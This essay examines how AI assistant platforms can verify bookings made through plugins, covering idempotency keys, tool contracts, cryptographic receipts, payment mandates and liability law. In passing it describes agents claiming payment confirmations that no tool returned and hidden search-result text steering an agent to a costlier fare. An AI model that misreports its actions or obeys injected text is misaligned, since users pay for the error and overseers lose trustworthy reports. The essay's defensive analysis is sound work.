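| Method | What the plugin must provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status query | A lasting record of each request, under an identifier that the harness knows | The record may leave out requests that are still in progress |
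| Preview, then commit | An offer that holds the seat and price, and that the user can accept only once | The message that accepts the offer may time out |
| Compensating action | A cancellation or refund that the harness can safely repeat | The airline may charge a fee, or the agent may cancel the wrong ticket |
| Handing the case to a person | A contact with access to the records, and a reference number | The person may be slow, or see only the plugin's version |

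A status query is most useful if it covers requests in progress. Li gave some harnesses perfect knowledge of the current state, and their actions took effect exactly once in 80% of runs with faults, compared with 72% for agents without help. The rate was 87% for harnesses that could also see requests still on their way. Nearly all of their remaining duplicates came from requests that the network delivered twice to services without keys.

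A preview shows the user an action's consequences while they can still refuse it. For the flight, the plugin would return the itinerary, the total and the cancellation terms, and issue the ticket only after a separate request to commit. *Agent-First Tool API* similarly splits creating a support ticket into several phases, while a search needs only one. If the airline accepts each offer at most once, the offer number serves as an idempotency key, so the harness can safely repeat the commit request.

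A compensating action reverses an effect without erasing it. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, which seems right, since the customer was out of pocket for a while and may have paid an overdraft fee. The cancellation also has its own response and effect. It can time out, and the harness then needs to confirm it in the same way as the booking. Identifying the right ticket is especially important, because cancelling both would leave the traveller worse off than keeping the duplicate.

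Handing over to a person worked well in Li's simulation, but the conditions were generous, since the simulated operator could see everything that had happened and always answered truthfully within 15 minutes. When a service offered no way to check, the leading models turned to the operator in 87% of faulty runs, and only 13% of those actions ended in a duplicate. Where the agents could check, about 30% ended in a duplicate, because the agents trusted a read that did not yet show the late request.

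A safety feature can also discourage an agent from seeking help. In one of Li's harnesses, the agent was told that the harness would verify any write before repeating it, but the check couldn't detect a request still on its way. With this harness, GPT-6 Sol referred only 3% of its late requests to the operator, down from 12%, and its duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

### Checking a command and checking its effect

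Some tools that seem to confirm an action check something else. A harness can check the request before sending it, the response after it arrives, or the state of the world. Only the last check shows whether, for example, the user has a flight.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied ways to check commands before they run. One checker tested 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, for correct syntax, an installed program of that name, and options listed in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors and never rejected a valid command, but the share they caught depends on the test set, in which Althoubi had created equal numbers of four kinds of error.

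Althoubi's tests on edits to program files are more relevant to bookings. An edit can identify its target by position, such as "replace line 40", or by quoting the text to be replaced. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted it in 99.1% of cases, while edits that had to match the quoted text exactly either worked or failed with an error. A request to book "the third flight in the list" has the same weakness as a line number, because the list may have changed. An unreadable offer number is only a little better, so the request could also include the expected date and price, and the service could refuse the booking if they no longer match.

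These checks take only about 2.5 milliseconds per command, and they stop some mistakes before they do harm. But Althoubi does not try to judge whether a valid command is the right one, and assumes that nobody is trying to cheat and that the system carries out commands faithfully. A platform can't make these assumptions about a remote plugin. Even if a booking request is valid and names the right flight, the airline may not have issued the ticket.

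*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the response. It gives every tool a contract, written {*P*} *t* {*Q*} in a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. The precondition *P* must hold before the harness may call the tool *t*, and the postcondition *Q* must hold before the harness accepts the result. Only results that pass can enter the system's store of accepted facts.

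On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with full contracts. Its success rate fell to 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either. The contracts blocked 29.4% of calls, including 6.3% that returned an empty result with a success status. These figures suggest that the contracts help agents finish tasks, but they don't show how many of the blocked calls were wrong.

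ToolGate uses "postcondition" more narrowly than Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues do. Its postconditions test the tool's result against the store of accepted facts, without checking the outside world. In one example, a user asks for the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the contract also requires humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result and tries another tool. It would have accepted any numeric temperature if the result had included humidity.

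Trying another tool after a bad response is dangerous when the task is a booking, though it is reasonable for a weather lookup. If a travel plugin issues a ticket but leaves a required field out of its response, Liu and colleagues' algorithm discards the response, leaves its store of facts unchanged and moves on to the next suitable tool. If that tool is another travel plugin, it would sell the user a second ticket. The algorithm would need a separate rule for tools that take actions, so that after a bad response it checks whether the action went through.

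### Who answers the check?

Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it depends on the check returning accurate information. If the travel plugin itself answers the check, a reliable plugin whose first reply was lost will usually show whether the booking went through. But a deceptive plugin that returned "booked" without booking anything can return the same fake reservation every time the harness checks. Such a plugin can also accept an idempotency key and ignore it.

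The harness therefore needs an outside record, such as the airline's entry for the reference number and the passenger's surname. A card issuer can confirm a $420 charge, but not that the money bought a seat. An email receipt is good evidence if the airline sent it, but much weaker if the plugin did. A calendar entry proves nothing if the agent wrote it, as happened in the flight booking that Baek and colleagues describe. Alternatively, the airline could sign its confirmation cryptographically, so that the plugin could pass it on but not forge it.

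Checking an action through an independent source may require permissions that the user would rather not give, such as access to a mailbox or bank account. For a $420 ticket, it may be simplest for the assistant to give the user the airline's reference number and suggest that they look it up on the airline's website before closing the chat.

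## What do signatures and execution proofs show about a response?

How much a signed confirmation from the airline would help depends on what the user wants to know, because cryptographic checks on a response can support very different claims:

- **Origin:** this server sent the message.
- **Integrity:** nobody altered it on the way.
- **Program:** this particular code produced it.
- **Truth:** the statement in it is true.

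| Mechanism | Origin | Integrity | Program | Truth | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS connection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only the two ends of the connection |
| Response signed by the server | Yes | Yes | No | No | Anyone with the server's public key |
| Third-party TLS proof | Yes | Yes | No | No | The verifier, and anyone who trusts it |
| Hardware attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone who trusts the chip |
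| Receipt signed by the harness | As the harness recorded it | Yes, from then on | No | No | Anyone who trusts the harness |

The "Truth" column has one large exception. Sometimes the signer's own records decide what is true, and then proof of origin is almost enough.

### What does TLS prove, and to whom?

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol behind the "s" in "https". When a platform connects to a plugin, the server first proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on a secret session key *k*. The sender then attaches an authentication code to each message *m*:

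*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

Only someone who has *k* can compute *t*, so the recipient can detect any change. The platform can therefore be confident that "$420" came from the plugin's web address and that nobody altered it in transit.

A TLS client can't prove to anyone else what the server sent. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that the client has the same key *k* as the server, so it can forge any part of the session by replacing a message *m* with *m′* and computing MAC(*k*, *m′*).

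The plugin is itself a client when it asks the airline for a fare. If the airline returns $360, the plugin can change its copy to $420, compute a matching code and show the platform a valid-looking record of a fare the airline never returned.

### Signed responses

Digital signatures avoid this problem by using two keys. The airline signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the plugin changes one digit of the fare, the check fails.

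The airline has to sign more than the price. Otherwise the plugin could attach a signed $420 price to a different flight, or present last week's fare as today's. A useful signed quote would include the flight, its date, the total price, the time of the quote and a random number that the platform chose for this request.

Server-side signing only works if the airline cooperates. Zhang and colleagues object that it is expensive to adopt and lets the server's operator decide which data users can prove to others.

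Some proposals for MCP sign the plugin's description instead. *ETDI* (2025) addresses MCP's lack of a way to verify that tool definitions are authentic. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, the host fetches a signed manifest before it uses a server, and refuses the server if the signing key isn't on the host's list or isn't authorized for the claimed security level. These signatures help a host decide which plugin to connect to, but they don't cover the fares that the plugin later returns.

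### Letting a third party into the connection

DECO and TLSNotary can prove where data came from without the server's help. TLSNotary is the older project, but its developers rebuilt it in 2022 after DECO drew the Ethereum Foundation's attention to the idea, according to TLSNotary (2025).

Both systems add a verifier to the TLS connection. In the flight example, the plugin would be the prover, the platform the verifier and the airline the server:

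1. During the handshake, the plugin and the platform each get a share of the session keys, so the plugin can't forge the airline's messages alone. They run the client's side of the connection through secure multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a joint result without revealing the inputs.
2. The plugin queries the airline and commits to the reply, which means that it can't change its copy later.
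3. The plugin reveals the part with the fare and hides the rest, such as its password. The platform checks the revealed part against the commitment.

The airline doesn't have to change anything, because to its server this is a standard TLS connection.

A plugin that can hide part of the reply can also cheat by showing a real fragment out of context. For example, it could reveal a genuine "$420" that is the price of the wrong flight, one on 10 May. Zhang and colleagues call this a context-integrity attack. DECO prevents it by requiring the prover, here the plugin, to show that the fragment came from the right place in the reply.

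A platform that doesn't want to take part in every connection can have a notary do so instead and sign a commitment to the data. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, a verifier should accept the signed commitment only if it trusts the notary, and can ask for signatures from several notaries in case one colludes with the prover.

These proofs are much slower than an ordinary web request. DECO took 2.85 seconds for the handshake and 2.52 seconds for the query over a wide-area network. Its sample applications needed another 3 to 13 seconds for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about the data is true without revealing the data. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* projects that the prover would upload about 39 MB to prove a 1 KB request and a 100 KB response. TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2. A roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops it, lists work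 on TLS 1.3 as paused and plans a production release for the second half of 2026.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) measured how much TLSNotary slows calls to five language models. The first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call, and the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long. The paper describes the overhead as typically below three times, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The delay grows because each call resends the whole conversation, so a single fare query should stay near the lower figures.

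A platform that can query the airline itself doesn't need these proofs, since ordinary TLS already assures it that the response came from the airline. The proofs are useful when only the plugin has an account with the airline. Even then, the platform should ask for proof of a reservation lookup rather than of the booking request, since Zhang and colleagues advise using queries that are safe to repeat.

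### Proving which program ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep a program's code and data safe even from the machine's owner. In hardware attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running. Town Crier, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, used a TEE to fetch web data over TLS and sign it with a key kept inside the hardware. The recipient must trust the chip and the program, but not the machine's operator.

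Zhang and colleagues designed DECO to avoid relying on trusted execution environments (TEEs), because researchers had found attacks on this hardware. A single broken TEE could also leak the user's login details. But TEEs are fast. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, sending calls through a proxy in a TEE added only about 1% to 20% to the response time.

Attestation could help with plugins that change after approval. If the plugin ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the platform could check that the same program handled every call. It could also get some evidence about whether the plugin secretly does anything beyond its stated task. For example, if the published code deletes passport numbers after each booking, and only the airline receives them outside the TEE, the operator can't sell them.

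Someone still has to read the code, because a program that adds $60 to every fare gets just as valid an attestation as one that leaves fares unchanged. Even a program that leaves fares unchanged will pass on any errors in its fare data.

Cryptographic proofs of computation remove the need to trust the chip, but Grigor and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 10,000 times the computing resources of running the program normally. They also don't show that the output is true. Basu (2026) notes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that a model can compute a hallucination correctly, and the proof will still be valid.

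### The oracle problem

Blockchain researchers ran into a similar problem with smart contracts, programs that run on a shared ledger and can pay out money automatically. A contract that insures travellers against delays can't look up when a flight landed, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. The oracle problem is how to ensure that this data is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with it.

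TLSNotary states that its protocol doesn't solve the problem. The verifier can be sure which server the data came from, but the smart contract didn't take part in the connection, so it has to trust the verifier.

In DECO's formal definition, the prover sends a query to a server *S* and receives a response *R*. The verifier learns only the identity of *S* and the value of Stmt(*R*), where Stmt is an agreed statement such as "*R* > $1,000". Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is honest, so they can treat *R* as the truth. Grigor and colleagues likewise assume that outside services work as specified. But with a plugin, the platform often needs to find out whether the server is honest.

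Smart contracts can query several oracles and accept the majority answer. This protects them from one dishonest oracle, but not from an error in a source that all the oracles use.

A platform has more options than a smart contract. It can contact the airline, ask the user or delay the payment, and it doesn't have to convince strangers on a public ledger. But it also has to find out what its own calls did, and proof that data came from a website shows only where the data was read from, not what a call did.

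### Who signs a tool receipt?

Several recent projects produce signed records of what agents do. They differ mainly in who has the signing key. Basu's NabaOS gives it to the harness, while *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives it to the service that the agent calls. Google's payment protocol, AP2, has both the buyer's side and the seller's side sign (*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*).

| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who signs | Who checks | Measured cost |
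|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | Tool name, time, hashes of the request and the response | Harness | Harness | Under 15 ms per answer |
| Figuera | Hashes of the request and the response, status, time | Called service | The agent's owner | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to check |
| AP2 | The purchase, its price and the user's approval | Merchant, and the user or agent | Merchant and payment firms | No timings in the specification |

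In NabaOS, the harness signs a receipt for every tool call and then compares the model's claims with the receipts. The model never gets the signing key, so it can't fake a receipt for a call it didn't make. Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers. A system like this might have caught the agent that claimed to see a payment confirmation no tool had returned.

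Basu also reports that claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and that most of the rest were wrong because the tool returned bad data. That percentage depends on how often tools gave bad data in the benchmark, so it would be lower for an unreliable plugin. Basu states that changing the number of results in a receipt would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves that number out. To detect a change, the harness would have to recount the results from the original response.

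NabaOS uses a shared secret key for its receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, as with TLS. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) instead has a proxy outside the model sign receipts with a private key. These receipts record separately whether the call ran and whether it succeeded.

Figuera objects to letting an agent's operator keep the only record of what the agent did. In his protocol, Sello, the called service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that shows any later alteration. Each receipt is 467 bytes. The reported timings exclude the network delay of reaching a public log.

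Sello protects the owner from a dishonest agent or operator, but with plugins, the dishonest party may be the plugin itself. A dishonest travel plugin can sign "success" for a booking that doesn't exist. The receipt would at least make it hard for the plugin to deny later that it had reported success. Figuera acknowledges that a log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and that no services had adopted Sello.

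According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its systems can recognise it when a developer sends it back, and OpenAI's strict tool schemas check only the structure of a call. Neither measure authenticates the plugin's response.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, points out that a fully signed record of tool calls can be acceptable as evidence even if the agent didn't do what it was supposed to. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) accordingly reports whether a record is intact separately from whether it supports the agent's claim.

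### Payment mandates

AP2 is more directly useful for the flight, because it ties the user's approval to a particular price. A purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the ticket and the total of $420.
2. A trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code rather than a language model, shows the checkout to the user. The user signs a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
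3. The user's payment provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
4. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, and requests the payment.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If someone changes $420 to $480, the hash no longer matches. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that using the Payment Mandate for a different checkout fails for the same reason. An unreadable offer number does not protect the user against either.

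The user can also sign limits in advance, such as a flight to Lisbon on 3 May for at most $450, and let the agent sign the final purchase. But *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) warns that AP2 doesn't guarantee that the information a mandate is based on is trustworthy. If hidden text in the search results leads the agent to pick a $450 fare over a $360 one, every signature will still be valid. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) also cites studies of attacks that reuse a mandate or redirect it to another context.

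If the merchant is a travel agency, its final receipt shows that the agency accepted the order, not that the airline issued a ticket.

### When is a signature nearly enough?

An airline's signed confirmation proves that someone with the airline's key signed it. For a reservation, this is nearly all the user needs, because the airline's records determine whether the reservation exists. The remaining risks are that someone stole the key, that the platform accepted a key that wasn't the airline's, and that the airline has since changed the booking.

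A bank's signed commitment to pay $420 is similar. The bank's statement creates the commitment, so the user only has to ask whether the bank will honour it, not whether the statement is accurate. A merchant's signed price is also good evidence of what that merchant offered, but not of what the airline charges on its own website.

If a weather service signs a forecast of 24°C for Lisbon on 3 May, the signature shows who made the forecast, but the service's records don't determine the actual temperature. An airline's records do determine when a flight is scheduled to leave, so its signature establishes the scheduled time, but not whether fog will keep the plane on the ground.

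## Who answers for a result or an action that nobody verified?

If a lost reply leaves the traveller with two tickets to Lisbon, the traveller will usually have to pay for the second one under the contracts that come with today's assistants.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps, such as making a restaurant reservation. OpenAI does not verify third-party apps and warns users to enable only those they know and trust. Users who let an assistant make purchases must also monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

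Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for every action its assistant takes for them, and tell them not to rely on any action without independently confirming it. This is sensible advice for a flight, but it asks users to do a check that the platform often can't do itself. The terms also cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. If the cap holds up in court, someone on the free version could recover only $100 of a $420 ticket.

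Loyal Agents, a project that promotes duties of loyalty and care for AI products, surveyed the terms of four consumer assistants, including these two. It found that all four left the risk with the user, and that paying for a subscription made no real difference. The businesses an assistant connects to may disclaim responsibility too. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes a clause from the grocery service Instacart under which customers connect automated systems at their own risk.

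### What plugin developers promise

Developers promise much more than platforms do. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a developer is solely responsible for how a plugin works and for supporting its users, must not deceive them, and must cover OpenAI's losses if somebody sues over the plugin's responses. Anthropic's directory terms contain a similar indemnity. But developers make these promises to the platform, so the traveller, who is not a party to either agreement, may have no right to enforce them.

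OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* call for accurate results, no hidden side effects, and tools that are either safe to retry or carry a warning that retries may repeat their effects. A travel plugin that followed these rules would be much less likely to sell a duplicate ticket. The guidelines bind developers because the developer terms incorporate them.

Neither platform can test most of this. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer of an MCP plugin supplies eight test cases, a video and, if the plugin requires a login, a test account with sample data. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. These scans would be unlikely to detect a plugin that began adding $60 to real customers' fares without changing its description.

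Anthropic labels the plugins, or "connectors", in its directory. It screens "Community" connectors automatically, and reviewers test each tool in a "Verified" connector. The Verified label is not a security audit or a guarantee of performance, and the developer can change the tools after the review.

OpenAI requires plugins to leave request numbers and timestamps out of their responses unless they are strictly necessary to answer the user's query. This limits needless data, but it may make disputes harder to settle. For example, a traveller trying to prove that two charges came from one order would want those details.

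Both companies also restrict payments. OpenAI's directory allows commerce only in physical goods, and normally requires the user to pay on the seller's site. Anthropic's directory policy excludes software that carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic agrees in writing. Under these rules, the Lisbon plugin would probably have to stop at the search and send the user to a web page to buy the ticket. I think this protects the traveller more than anything else in either rulebook, because the traveller deals directly with the seller and sees the seller's confirmation. The payment rules don't cover unpaid reservations, messages or deletions, or plugins that users add from outside the directory.

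### How the duties compare

The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and sanitise their outputs. Most of what would protect the traveller is only a recommendation to the client, including confirmation prompts, result checks and logging. The requirements are conditions for conforming to the standard, and the protocol cannot enforce them.

| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | MCP specification |
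|---|---|---|---|
| Review the plugin | Reviews before listing and scans daily, but accepts no duty to do so | Screens before listing and may test the tools later, but accepts no duty to monitor | No rule for tool calls |
| Validate results | Developer should return accurate results | User should confirm independently | Client should check them |
| Obtain consent | Platform chooses the prompt, partly from the developer's labels | Developer must label tools; user is responsible for all actions | Client should ask before sensitive operations |
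| Keep logs | No duty on the developer | No duty on the developer | Client should log tool use |
| Handle complaints | Developer must give a support contact | Developer must offer support and fix problems in reasonable time | No rule |

Anthropic collects the contents of tool calls and the servers' responses, so some of the evidence in a dispute may exist even though the directory rules don't require developers to keep the rest.

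### What does the user approve?

When the traveller presses "Allow" on a prompt to book a $420 flight, they approve only the request on the screen, not a second booking or the sale of their passport number.

Users are not always asked to confirm an action. OpenAI uses the developer's own labels to help decide when ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex ask for confirmation. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), the command-line version of Codex always requires approval for a tool marked as destructive, but under permissive settings it may run a tool marked as read-only without approval, even if the label is false. The MCP specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the platform must decide which servers to trust.

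An earlier version of the guidelines in OpenAI's *Plugins* required developers to justify each label in detail. The current version drops this requirement and relies on an automated review to flag mistakes. It also warns that labels don't replace human confirmation of irreversible operations.

People often pay little attention to prompts. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 phone users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of the participants in each study paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and 3% of the survey respondents could answer three questions about what permissions meant.

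However, a warning's design can make a large difference to whether users heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined millions of browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers also had different users and showed the warnings in different circumstances, so design may not explain the whole gap.

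These studies are old, and neither involved an AI agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. To measure attention, someone would have to insert bad requests and count how many users approved them.

A platform could improve the prompt it shows before a retry. If it just repeats "Book flight, $420?", a traveller who thinks the first attempt failed will naturally agree. "The first attempt may have gone through. Book again and risk paying twice?" would let them make an informed choice.

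### What does the law settle?

Contracts can't exclude every kind of liability, so some general law applies whatever the terms provide. No court appears to have applied any of the three legal texts below to a plugin call. Few such cases may ever reach a court, since the sums are usually small and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide for arbitration. (Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.)

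#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

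The decision doesn't bind other courts. It is a good guide to a case where an airline's plugin misstates the airline's rules, but a much weaker one if the assistant makes up a booking, because the platform doesn't sell the flight and has told the user to check. A court would have to decide whether the platform owed the traveller a duty of care and whether it was reasonable for the traveller to believe the assistant.

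#### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. Under section 14, two "electronic agents", meaning automated programs, can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. So the second ticket may be a valid purchase even though nobody wanted it.

Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

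It's unclear whether this would help our traveller, who made no error. The harness sent the second request, and a court could treat the harness as the traveller's tool and count its mistakes as the traveller's own, or it could decide that the provision doesn't cover the harness. A review step at checkout would probably also defeat the claim, because it gives the buyer a chance to correct the error.

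The same section also covers parties that agree to use a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. I think an agreement to use idempotency keys might count as such a procedure, but no court has tested this reading.

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and can also cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Contracts can't exclude this liability. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

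But the directive would not cover the cost of the second ticket, because it applies to death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and excludes purely financial loss. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a false fare on its own. It could apply if a plugin reported that it had switched off a heater but had left it on, and the house burned down.

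In such a case, the claimant would not need access to the remote service's internal workings to begin a claim. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Only this one of the three texts directly addresses the problem that the company being sued holds the records.

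### The platform or the plugin's operator?

The case for holding the platform responsible is that it writes the harness, chooses which plugins to list, and sets their terms. The platform decides whether to retry after a timeout and whether the assistant may announce "your flight is booked" without a check. Travellers deal with the assistant, and many will not know which company runs the plugin. The platform can also spread the cost of rare errors over millions of users.

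On the other hand, only the plugin's operator controls and can observe what its server does. A platform that had to pay for every false response would be insuring thousands of businesses whose records it can't inspect, and would probably list only large companies' plugins. The operator could also become careless if somebody else paid for its mistakes.

Both arguments are right about different parts of the call. A common principle in the economics of law is to place the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. For a double booking, that depends on where the second order came from:

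| How the second ticket came about | What the platform's log would show | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness resent the request without the key that the plugin accepts | Two requests, at least one without a key | Platform |
| The harness reused the key, but the plugin ignored it | Two requests with one key | Plugin operator |
| The plugin falsely marked its booking tool as safe to repeat | Two requests and the false label | Plugin operator, though the platform chose to believe the label |
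| The plugin's own request to the airline timed out, and it tried again | One request | Plugin operator, or the airline if it ignored a key |
| The model called the tool again, and the user approved an identical prompt | Two requests and two approvals | Platform, with a clearer prompt |
| The plugin accepts no keys, and the first request was only late | Two requests without keys | Plugin operator, by supporting keys; platform, by not retrying |

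The traveller could not have prevented the first four, and in the fifth they lacked the information to refuse. Terms that make the traveller solely responsible therefore assign the loss to the party least able to avoid it. A fairer default would hold the platform responsible for the requests it sends and for any success it claims without evidence, and the operator responsible for what happens after a correct request arrives.

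This division depends on records. The platform's log can show whether there was one request or two, and the keys show whether a repeat could be recognised as one. Only the operator and the airline can show how many orders the plugin sent on. A platform could require every booking plugin it lists to accept keys and to keep a record of each order for as long as a customer can dispute the charge.
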